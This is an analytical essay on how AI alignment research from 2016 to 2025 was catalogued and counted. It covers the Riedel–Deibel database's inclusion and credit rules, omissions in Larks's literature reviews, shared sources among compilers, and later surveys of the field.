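Riedel and Deibel aimed for near-complete coverage only of work that 17 "safety organizations" produced from 2016 to 2020 in traditional formats, such as journal articles, conference papers, books and manuscripts. This group contains about 360 items. The database also has about 570 other items, including blog posts, older papers and work from elsewhere, but its coverage of these is patchy. Nearly all the charts use only the first group.

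The 17 organisations on the list include all ten groups that recur in the other documents. The other seven are FLI, BERI, GPI, the Median Group, the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (a policy centre in Washington) and AI Safety Camp, where people early in their careers try out research. Google Brain and the Australian National University had sections in Larks's 2018 edition but are not on the list.

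Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if it was "directly motivated by" the challenge of making transformative AI go well and contributed something to it. It also had to be written for researchers and contain real content on safety. They left out popular books but kept Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which sold widely but contained a lot of research. They set a very low standard of quality for papers and did not require peer review, but a blog post had to be fairly well known in the community.

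They then sorted the papers into technical safety, which covers designing and understanding AI systems, and meta safety, which covers forecasting, governance, strategy and policy. Philosophy papers could go in either class. A paper on Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about how to choose when someone has already predicted your choice, counts as technical because it bears on how an AI should make decisions, while one on how society ought to use AI counts as meta.

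Riedel and Deibel had more than 1,500 papers to classify, so they must have rejected several hundred. They kept rejected papers in their library under the label "NotSafety" and gave borderline ones a separate label. This is unusually helpful to historians, who can see what they considered and left out. Larks rarely gave that information.

### Judging why someone wrote a paper

The test of motive was the hardest to apply, because Riedel and Deibel had to guess whether a paper would have existed without concern about transformative AI. There was far too much safety-relevant work to include all of it, and they did not want to require authors to mention transformative AI, since some worked in places where that would seem strange.

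Jacob Steinhardt objected in the comments that this favoured well-known organisations. The database included AugMix, a method by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues for making image classifiers more reliable. It omitted another paper from the same year with the same first author, which had four times as many citations and would have topped the 2019 list by a wide margin. Steinhardt said the main difference was that AugMix had co-authors at DeepMind. He thought the bias hurt PhD students most, and said he was biased himself because he had worked with one of the students he named.

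Riedel replied that the bias was towards safety organisations, not large ones, and that small organisations might even have had an advantage because they tended to answer his emails. But he agreed that he had no easy way to track researchers outside the organisations, and that this was unfair to them. He added the papers Steinhardt had named, but predicted he would drop them at the next review because their motives were too near-term.

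Steinhardt answered that by this standard about half of the DeepMind papers should be removed too, since they were on almost the same topics. Riedel said he would drop most of those as well. This is a serious problem for anyone using the totals, because DeepMind was one of the largest producers of technical work in the database, and Riedel was willing to remove a large part of its output within a day of publishing the figures.

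He also gave a different account of the test in this exchange. He said that "motivation" referred to whether a topic was unusually likely to lead to results on the safety of transformative AI, not to an author's altruism. That test concerns the research itself, whereas the published rule concerns whether someone would have written the paper anyway. A paper can pass one test and fail the other. For example, verification, which involves trying to prove that a neural network will behave within set limits, may be very useful for advanced AI even if most people working on it have never thought about the subject.

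Alex and colleagues, including Riedel, later tested how well other people could apply the written rules. They gave crowd workers the rules and 50 labelled examples, then asked them to classify 100 papers. Five workers labelled each paper, and the researchers used the most common answer. They scored the answers with F1, which penalises both wrongly including and wrongly excluding papers and has a maximum of 1.

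The crowd workers scored 0.609 and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, scored 0.656. Always giving the more common answer scored only 0.344, but random guessing is a fairer baseline and would have scored about 0.5, because the two classes were almost equal in size. The workers had no special knowledge of AI safety, so their score is weak evidence about whether two alignment researchers would agree. But the written rules were clearly not enough for an outsider to reproduce the database.

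### Dividing credit between organisations

Riedel and Deibel linked a paper to an organisation if an author listed the organisation as an affiliation or the paper acknowledged funding from it. In a few cases they added a link because the organisation told them it had very probably supported the author at the time, or removed one because the organisation said its support had been very minor. These changes made the links more accurate, but also gave organisations some influence over their own totals.

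When several organisations had a link to the same paper, Riedel and Deibel divided the credit equally. For a paper with n organisations and c citations:

credit to each organisation = 1/n papers and c/n citations

If two organisations share a paper with 40 citations, each gets half a paper and 20 citations. If each got full credit, adding up the organisations' totals would count the paper and its citations twice.

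Splitting credit equally between organisations is simple but often wrong, as Riedel and Deibel acknowledged. For the 2018 paper on Atari games, which Larks listed under DeepMind alone, an equal split gives DeepMind and OpenAI half each. Splitting credit by number of authors would give DeepMind two-thirds. None of these figures shows who had the idea or did most of the work.

The method also seems to divide credit only among the 17 organisations. If so, a paper by one DeepMind researcher and five people at an unlisted university would count as one full paper for DeepMind. AugMix is a likely example, since its first author was a PhD student.

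The links do not cover much of some groups' work. Researchers did not have to acknowledge BERI's help, and Riedel and Deibel took only the featured articles from AI Impacts' blog and wiki. Apart from some blog posts, MIRI's only entries for 2020 were papers that had first appeared several years earlier.

A table of collaborations shows what share of each organisation's papers also had a link to each of the others. The same joint papers can give different shares in two organisations' rows because the organisations have different totals. If a small group with four papers wrote two of them with a large group that has 40, the small group's row would show 50% and the large group's 5%.

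Riedel and Deibel published the organisations' totals only as charts. In the text they name CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors to technical safety, but they do not rank the four or name the leaders in meta safety. Citations were so unequally distributed that they enlarged part of the citation chart to make the smaller totals visible. They also released the data as spreadsheets, so a historian can calculate exact totals or divide the credit differently.

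### Why did technical papers fall in 2020?

The most surprising result was a fall in technical papers between 2019 and 2020. The figures for everyone outside the 17 organisations are the total minus those organisations' papers.

| Technical safety work | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 | −23 (−32%) |
| Papers from everyone else | 19 | 32 | +13 (+68%) |
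| All papers | 92 | 82 | −10 (−11%) |
| All papers and web content | 125 | 161 | +36 (+29%) |

Technical research shrank by a third, shrank slightly or grew by more than a quarter, depending on the row. Meta-safety research did not fall. The drop appeared at many organisations, including the four largest technical contributors, so neither MIRI's secrecy nor a bad year at one laboratory can explain it.

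Riedel and Deibel considered several explanations and found none convincing. Late reporting by the organisations is probably the best of these. Riedel and Deibel also found papers through earlier reviews, which could not list later papers. But both delays should have affected meta safety too. Late discovery should also have reduced the number of papers from outside the organisations, yet that number rose.

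A version of this explanation that Riedel and Deibel did not suggest fits better. Most of the fall was in conference papers, and NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, takes place in December. Organisations might not have reported their NeurIPS papers by the time the database came out, which would have affected technical work much more than policy work. A later snapshot could test this, because the total for 2020 should be higher if papers were missing.

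Re-dating manuscripts on publication makes the recorded fall in 2020 harder to explain, because it tends to inflate the count for the latest year. Suppose researchers post ten manuscripts every year, and five of them appear in a journal the following year. At the end of 2020, the database would show 15 papers for 2020 (ten new ones and five from 2019) but only ten for 2019 (five still unpublished and five from 2018). Output would appear to have grown by half when it had not changed. Without re-dating, the recorded fall might have been even larger.

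The pandemic might explain the fall, which was mostly in conference papers, but only if it disrupted some kinds of work more than others. Conference papers on meta safety increased in the same year, and so did technical papers from outside the organisations. The counts contain no direct evidence that the pandemic had such an uneven effect.

Researchers might also have switched to blog posts. If the totals in the last row of the table cover all organisations, as the row above does, technical web items rose from 33 to 79. This would more than make up for the missing papers, but a typical blog post contains less research than a typical paper. Riedel and Deibel also collected posts almost at random, so the rise could simply mean that they found more of the recent ones. In a later comment, they counted 358 web items in the whole database, of which 161 came from the Alignment Forum, LessWrong and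 the Effective Altruism Forum. (The match with the 2020 total in the table is a coincidence.)

The count of papers from elsewhere rose from 19 to 32, which offsets more than half of the fall at the 17 organisations. This rise could also reflect a real movement of research away from those organisations, but Riedel and Deibel knew that they covered outside work badly, and Steinhardt's comments confirmed it. He persuaded Riedel to add papers, including at least one from 2019, so the figure of 19 was out of date almost immediately.

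Because of the unexplained fall, Riedel and Deibel decided not to chart each organisation's output over time. This was sensible because the 50 technical papers of 2020 average about three per organisation, so a single missing or misclassified paper could change a group's total by a third. A trend for FHI could also be misleading, since the number of its technical papers in the database fell in the same year that the number of works in Larks's FHI section almost tripled. Larks included governance and subjects other than AI, and neither source can show whether FHI as a whole became more productive.

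### What counting adds to a reviewer's reading

The database corrects some of the weaknesses of relying on a single reader. Riedel and Deibel applied the same rules to every paper, even those they didn't enjoy or understand, and they recorded joint work that Larks's layout hid. Larks thanked them for lists of papers that he would probably have missed. Anyone who disagrees with a classification can change it in the spreadsheet and count again, which is impossible with Larks's verdicts.

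A count gives a short workshop paper the same weight as several years' work, and it doesn't measure whether either was correct. It also favours organisations that publish in traditional formats, so it mostly misses Ought's experiments and GCRI's private talks with congressional staff.

Riedel and Deibel called the drawbacks of counting papers or citations "massive". They thought citations measured at best how much people discussed a paper, and compared highly cited papers to the most discussed topics on Twitter, which are not the most important ones.

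Citation counts also favour older papers, which have had more time to collect citations. A paper that spent three years online before a journal published it has had longer to collect them than others with the same official date. The counts came from Google Scholar, which gave only a running total, so the database cannot show when people cited a paper. The software sometimes confused one paper with another, and Riedel and Deibel corrected the cases they noticed by hand. Blog posts usually had no count at all.

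A donor would need to know much more than paper and citation counts to compare organisations. *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations* (2021) describes an attempt to move towards numerical estimates of what such groups achieve. The attempt produced no figures that could rank them, partly because ranking would have required converting very different kinds of work into a common unit. Citations are not such a unit, because a citation of a paper on image classifiers does not represent the same amount of anything as a citation of a paper on nuclear war.

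The lists of most-cited papers have a similar weakness. Papers on the edge of the subject, such as those connected with driverless cars, have a wider audience and can dominate the rankings. Riedel and Deibel advised readers to start at the top and skip any paper that was not sufficiently about transformative AI. Readers who follow this advice have to know what the papers are about and make the same judgement that Riedel and Steinhardt could not agree on.

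## Omissions, shared sources and the test of hindsight

Steinhardt found gaps in Riedel and Deibel's database within a day because he knew the missing papers. Readers corrected Larks in much the same way, and several of them worked for the organisations he had described.

### What readers said was missing

CSER's director, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, posted a long correction to the 2018 edition. He listed 14 publications from that year's period that he said Larks had not covered, and one more that fell just outside it. The 14 covered a wide range of subjects:

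| Subject | Publications |
|---|---|
| Biodiversity, farming and invasive species | 4 |
| Global catastrophic risk in general | 2 |
| AI and the measurement of intelligence | 2 |
| Animal brains and behaviour | 2 |
| International governance | 1 |
| Biosecurity | 1 |
| Protection of disaster victims | 1 |
| Combining experts' forecasts | 1 |

Adding the 14 missing works would raise the number in CSER's entry from eight to 22, so their omission matters a great deal for a history of CSER. It matters much less for a history of alignment, because only two of them were mainly about AI. Larks seems to have known about at least one of the 14, since his source list includes "Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks", by six CSER researchers, though he did not summarise it.

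When a reader then asked Ó hÉigeartaigh which work he was proudest of, he named "Classifying Global Catastrophic Risks", the survey of emerging issues in biological engineering, the report on malicious uses of AI, and a paper on how British policymakers could represent future generations. None of these had its own summary in Larks's CSER section. Larks had put the malicious-use report under FHI, mentioned the British paper in passing and left out the other two. Ó hÉigeartaigh valued some of these for reasons that Larks's method did not cover. For example, CSER had presented the biology survey at international meetings on biological and chemical weapons.

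The absence of *Distill*, an interpretability journal, is more serious for a history of alignment. Larks said he lacked the time and expertise to cover it. One commenter suggested adding *Distill* to the Google Brain section because most of its contributors had some connection with Google. Another said some of its founders had recently joined OpenAI and it probably belonged in a category of its own. Larks's layout had no obvious place for a journal whose authors worked for different companies.

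Other comments corrected impressions more than facts. In 2018 Larks described FRI as having been "rather negative utilitarian" in the past, and called that doctrine absurd and potentially dangerous. In its strongest form, negative utilitarianism holds that only reducing suffering matters. Kaj Sotala, who worked at FRI, replied that some of his colleagues leaned towards it, but many held more moderate views that gave suffering special importance. He had moved away from it himself. Someone who read only the review could easily attribute the doctrine to the whole staff.

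In 2021 one of Ought's founders explained why Elicit, a research assistant, counted as alignment work. Developers can train a system on a whole task or break the task into smaller ones. Ought thought the second method might be safer if it worked as well as the first, and used Elicit to test this on jobs such as answering a scientific question from the published literature. The founder also hoped that Elicit would help people make good plans and work out what was true, since AI might otherwise be most useful for persuasion and goals that are easy to measure. Ought had an interest in presenting its product this way, but the explanation fits the question-splitting experiments it had been running since 2018.

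Some readers treated the review as a census of the field. After the 2021 edition, one wrote that about 90% of the research articles seemed to concern new ways of aligning a single AI system, and that hardly any discussed government policy. They concluded that there was far too little policy research. This may have been true, but Larks gave policy work less weight, so his selection would have made it look scarce even if it wasn't.

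### Pages that changed after publication

The 2018 edition originally had a full section on BERI. Only the heading remains, with a note in which Larks says he is "reluctantly complying" with BERI's request to remove the text. He gave no reason for the request. A historian therefore can't learn from the current page what Larks thought of BERI or what donors read about it.

At the end of the review, Larks recorded that he had removed this section and listed "many typos and other small fixes" among his other changes. He did not mark the individual changes, so a sentence on the page today may not be exactly what he published in December 2018.

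The comments can help here because readers often quoted the passage they were answering. Four passages quoted in 2018 comments, on reserves, CSER, FRI and the Long-Term Future Fund, match the current text, so Larks evidently did not rewrite them in response to criticism. A 2021 comment, however, records that he confused Open Philanthropy with OpenAI, a mistake he has since corrected on the page.

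Larks also posted the reviews on more than one website. The copies attracted different comments, and comparing them can reveal an edit that Larks made to only one. The Nonlinear Library, a podcast that uses computer voices to read forum posts aloud, recorded the Alignment Forum version of Larks's *2018 AI Alignment Literature Review and Charity Comparison* (2018). Later edits to the page cannot change the recording, but the podcast began well after 2018, so the recording may already include Larks's corrections. An Internet Archive copy from the first day or two after posting would be better evidence.

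Even the year of an edition can be confusing. *2018 AI Safety Literature Review and Charity* has 2018 in its web address but is apparently the 2017 edition, since it treats MIRI's 2017 review as covering the current year. A citation should therefore give the title, website and publication date, plus the date of any archived copy.

Some other authors made their changes easier to follow. Larsen and Lifland noted that they had rewritten their section on the Center for AI Safety after one of its employees commented, and they added a labelled update about CLR for the same reason. But they did not keep the old wording beside the new. Riedel and Deibel did better by releasing a fixed copy of their data on the day they published, separate from the library they could go on editing, so anyone can still repeat a count.

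### Why agreement is weak confirmation

Larks, Shah and the database's compilers shared many of their sources, so they may not have discovered a paper separately even if it appears in Larks's review, Shah's newsletter and the database.

Riedel and Deibel listed twelve reviews, bibliographies and guides as sources of papers, including Larks's series and Shah's spreadsheet. At least eight of the twelve, including MIRI's research agenda and a reading list from CHAI, had an author at one of the organisations whose papers Riedel and Deibel were counting. They thanked Larks for his feedback, and he thanked them for their lists of papers. Their post and his 2020 review link to each other.

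Larks read Shah's newsletter to find new work, and Shah used Larks's reviews to see what the newsletter had missed. Shah's talk on recent progress drew largely on his own review, so it can clarify the review's claims but is not independent evidence for them.

Shared sources also make a field look more completely covered than it is. Researchers sometimes use the overlap between two lists to estimate how many items exist in total:

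estimated total = (items on list A × items on list B) / items on both lists

Suppose there are 200 relevant papers and two people search for them separately. Each finds 100. If their searches are independent, about 50 papers will appear on both lists, and the formula gives a total of about 200, which is correct. If the second person instead starts from the first person's list, so that 80 papers appear on both, the estimate falls to 125. The two lists together contain 120 papers, so only five seem to be missing, when the real number is 80.

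These figures are invented, but the same thing could happen with alignment research. The papers that all the compilers missed would mostly be by people outside their network, such as the PhD students Steinhardt worried about.

The organisations were another shared source, since they sent lists of papers to both Larks and the database. Several also commented on Larks's drafts. The figure of about a year and a half for MIRI's 2018 reserves, for instance, was MIRI's own estimate, so finding it in another MIRI document would not independently confirm it.

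Disagreement between such closely connected sources can be more informative than agreement. Larks and GCRI counted different numbers of works for 2018, and comparing their lists revealed that GCRI had largely written two papers before the year began. If Larks had copied GCRI's total, readers would have had less reason to compare the lists.

### Records from outside the network

The papers themselves are the best check on who did the research. They usually list funders and each author's employer at the time, and arXiv keeps the date of every version. The papers are less reliable as a record of help from an organisation like BERI, which authors often did not mention.

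American charities also file Form 990, an annual tax return that reports their income, spending and the pay of their most senior staff. A historian can use MIRI's returns to check the budgets in Larks's reviews. CHAI and FHI were parts of universities and did not file separate returns. MIRI handled AI Impacts' money. DeepMind filed company accounts in Britain, but these covered the whole business, not just the safety team.

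Grant databases can fill some of these gaps. In 2021 Larks reported that FHI apparently could not raise money because of a university ban and therefore could not share its finances with him. Open Philanthropy's public list of grants shows what FHI had received from its largest known funder. But a grant may cover several years, and the public explanation can be very short. Larks complained that the explanation for FHI's $13.4 million grant in 2018 was even more minimal than the previous year's.

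Archived staff pages show who worked where, and Larks sometimes used the pages current at the time. The Effective Altruism Foundation told him in 2018 that it was now almost entirely focused on AI, but he noticed that its team page still listed several people who worked on wild animal suffering. They may have had separate funding, as the foundation said, or the page may have been out of date. A historian could compare captures of the page from different months to find out when their names were removed.

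The organisations also produced many of these records, so the records are not fully independent. But tax returns and staff pages serve a different purpose from appeals to donors, and false statements on a tax return carry legal penalties.

### What later surveys add

Larsen and Lifland spent about 75 hours on their overview, which appeared eight months after Larks's last edition. They estimated staff numbers for many groups, which Larks had rarely given:

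| Organisation | Estimate for 2022 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 35 technical staff |
| OpenAI | 30 alignment researchers |
| DeepMind | 20 to 25 people on two alignment teams |
| CHAI | About 20 full-time staff |
| FHI | About 20 people in total |
| MIRI | 11 research staff |

The three companies had about 85 to 90 people by this count, compared with about 51 at the other three organisations. This supports the idea that research had moved towards companies by 2022. But Anthropic's figure probably includes people who were not working on safety, and FHI's includes people who were not working on AI. There are no comparable estimates for 2018, so the table cannot show when any shift took place.

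This overview also had some ties to the earlier record. It lists Larks's reviews among its predecessors, and Lifland had worked with Riedel on the experiment that tested the database's rules.

In 2023 *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety* tried to index every active line of technical research its compilers could find. Gavin, one of the compilers, expected it to contain more than ten inaccurate claims. He also wrote that the field's agendas had "changed completely" over the previous five years. This seems exaggerated, because debate and CHAI's work on assistance both had headings in the 2025 edition.

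The firm Arb Research produced that later edition, *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025). Its compilers, who again included Gavin, spent about two hours on each entry. They processed every arXiv paper on alignment they could identify and all the year's Alignment Forum posts, using language models to help filter and sort the material. The new edition had about 800 links, up from about 300 in 2024 and 200 in 2023. The compilers attributed the increase both to growth in the field and to a more thorough search. Larks's source list had doubled in 2018 for the same two reasons, so neither increase measures growth in the field alone.

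Later surveys are useful for checking the early record, but they need to be verified themselves. The 2025 edition also had a kind of error that seems to be absent from Larks's reviews. Someone from AE Studio, a company that works on neglected approaches to alignment, commented that the company's entry listed three outputs with correct links but invented titles, and cited a critique that apparently did not exist. The commenter suspected that a language model had made these up, but did not know how many other entries had the same problem. The compilers told another reader that they had written the review themselves and had explained their use of language models.

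### Interpretability and human preferences in hindsight

The table compares the treatment of four subjects. The 2025 counts come from adding up the outputs under each heading in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025*. The outputs total 826, and some works may appear more than once.

| Subject | 2018–2021 | 2022–2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Larks left out *Distill*; Shah gave it a short section | About 80 people trying to reconstruct models' complete workings (Gavin) | 202 outputs |
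| Training on human preferences and related methods | Larks and Shah gave it little space | About 1,000 people (Gavin) | 18 outputs, but more than 500 people |
| Debate | Larks called the original paper excellent | One of DeepMind's approaches (Larsen and Lifland) | 6 outputs |
| Agent foundations | Prominent in Larks's MIRI sections; often missing from Shah's newsletter | MIRI's main approach (Larsen and Lifland) | 10 outputs |

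Interpretability made up about a quarter of the 2025 outputs, but none of the main compilers of 2018 to 2020 gave it nearly that much attention. Riedel and Deibel used the interpretability of deep learning, along with driverless cars, as an example of a near-term topic on the edge of their subject.

Their decision was reasonable given their rule about motive, because many machine learning researchers wanted to understand their models for ordinary scientific or commercial reasons. But the rule also excluded research that could become important to alignment whatever its motive.

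Larks's omission of *Distill* was a different sort of mistake. He never judged the research unimportant, and two readers told him in the comments that it was probably relevant. A historian can fairly call the omission a gap in the 2018 edition without relying on hindsight.

His doubts in 2021 about interpreting single neurons in language models were better founded. Many neurons respond to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to say what any one neuron represents.

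Researchers later tried to get around this by looking for meaningful patterns spread over many neurons. Sparse coding, the largest interpretability topic in the 2025 review, with 44 outputs, describes the activity at one point in a network as a sum:

x ≈ a₁f₁ + a₂f₂ + … + aₙfₙ

Here x is the activity, each f is a pattern that ideally represents one concept, and each a is the strength of that pattern. The calculation keeps almost all the strengths at zero, so only a few concepts are needed to describe x at any moment. Larks was right that single neurons would be difficult, but the field grew anyway.

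Interpretability's popularity does not prove that it will make AI safe. Larsen, who wrote most of the 2022 overview, thought Anthropic's approach would probably fail on much larger models because size was the main obstacle to understanding them. A year later Gavin suspected, with low confidence, that enough people were already working on the most ambitious kind of interpretability. By 2025 some researchers were using simpler tools on particular safety problems instead of trying to explain everything a model did.

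Learning from human preferences is harder to judge by the number of publications. By 2025, post-training teams at most large AI companies did this kind of work. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 people are involved "in some sense", but lists only 18 outputs for this general approach, fewer than half as many as for sparse coding. The staff estimate is lower than in 2023, but this does not show a decline, because both figures are rough and may cover different jobs.

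In 2018 Larks was lukewarm about the Atari paper that combined human preferences with demonstrations. He wrote that combining them made sense if both had some value. He was much more enthusiastic about the amplification and debate papers, calling both excellent. The 2025 review has no separate heading for amplification among its active agendas, and it lists only six outputs for debate.

Larks had good reason to value work on the problem of tasks too hard for an unaided person to judge, because simply collecting people's preferences does not solve it. Hindsight therefore does not show that Larks backed the wrong method, even if companies found the simpler technique more useful in their products.

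Larks left out OpenAI's 2019 paper on training language models with human preferences, which is harder to defend because he had reviewed the method the year before. He should have covered the paper, though he could hardly have predicted how widely companies would use the method.

The 2019 paper's commercial success also doesn't settle whether it was an important advance in safety. Larsen thought that Anthropic's work on making a language model helpful, honest and harmless did not address the main alignment problems. Gavin called this general approach "not really an agenda", though he thought it might reduce some risks.

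### Two of Larks's predictions

Larks's doubts about the Long-Term Future Fund are a clearer example of poor judgement. In 2018 he argued that the fund's old management must have come across plenty of projects worth supporting, so its lack of grants suggested a problem that new managers would not solve. A reader replied that finding more projects was one of the main reasons for the change. The reader also believed that the new managers did not control other large sums of money that were easier to spend, which Larks called a good point. He had therefore heard a good reason to expect improvement at the time, and he became a donor once the fund improved.

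Larks's prediction that campaigning among the general public would probably do more harm than good is harder to score. In 2023 Gavin called it "the Year of Governance and Advocacy" and noted that Barack Obama was "sort of talking about" alignment. Public attention had clearly grown, but that alone doesn't show whether it helped or hurt. A fair test would need to examine the policies that followed and whether they turned AI researchers against safety work, as Larks had feared.

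### Counting a much larger field

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, defined AI safety far more broadly. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that researchers released about 30,000 relevant articles between 2017 and 2022. Riedel and Deibel's whole database had about 930 items, including blog posts and older work, or roughly 3% of that number. Their main collection of about 360 is just over 1%.

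The difference comes mostly from what each project counted. ETO's prominent groups of articles included algorithmic fairness, gender bias, explainable machine learning and ways of detecting unfamiliar inputs. Larks mostly left out papers on bias, and Riedel and Deibel's rule about motive would have excluded many papers on the other subjects. ETO counted scholarly articles, so it would miss much of the argument on the Alignment Forum and nearly all of MIRI's informal work.

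The two counts also show different trends. ETO found that annual output grew by 315% between 2017 and 2022. Riedel and Deibel found fewer technical papers from their 17 organisations in 2020 than in 2019. Both results could be correct, because a small group of organisations can publish less while a much larger field grows.

The leading institutions also differed. Carnegie Mellon University, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Stanford were among the biggest producers in ETO's count, and Google came first for highly cited articles. None of the three universities is among the 17 organisations in Riedel and Deibel's database. About 40% of the articles had an American author, 19% a European one and 12% a Chinese one. The Chinese share could be too low because ETO left out articles without an English title or abstract. Even so, 12% is about 3,600 articles, several times the size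 of Riedel and Deibel's entire database.

ETO's total shows how misleading it would be to call Larks's reviews a record of AI safety research in the broad sense. It cannot show whether he missed an important paper about aligning AGI, because it includes so many papers he never meant to cover. Even on ETO's definition, AI safety made up only about 2% of all AI research.
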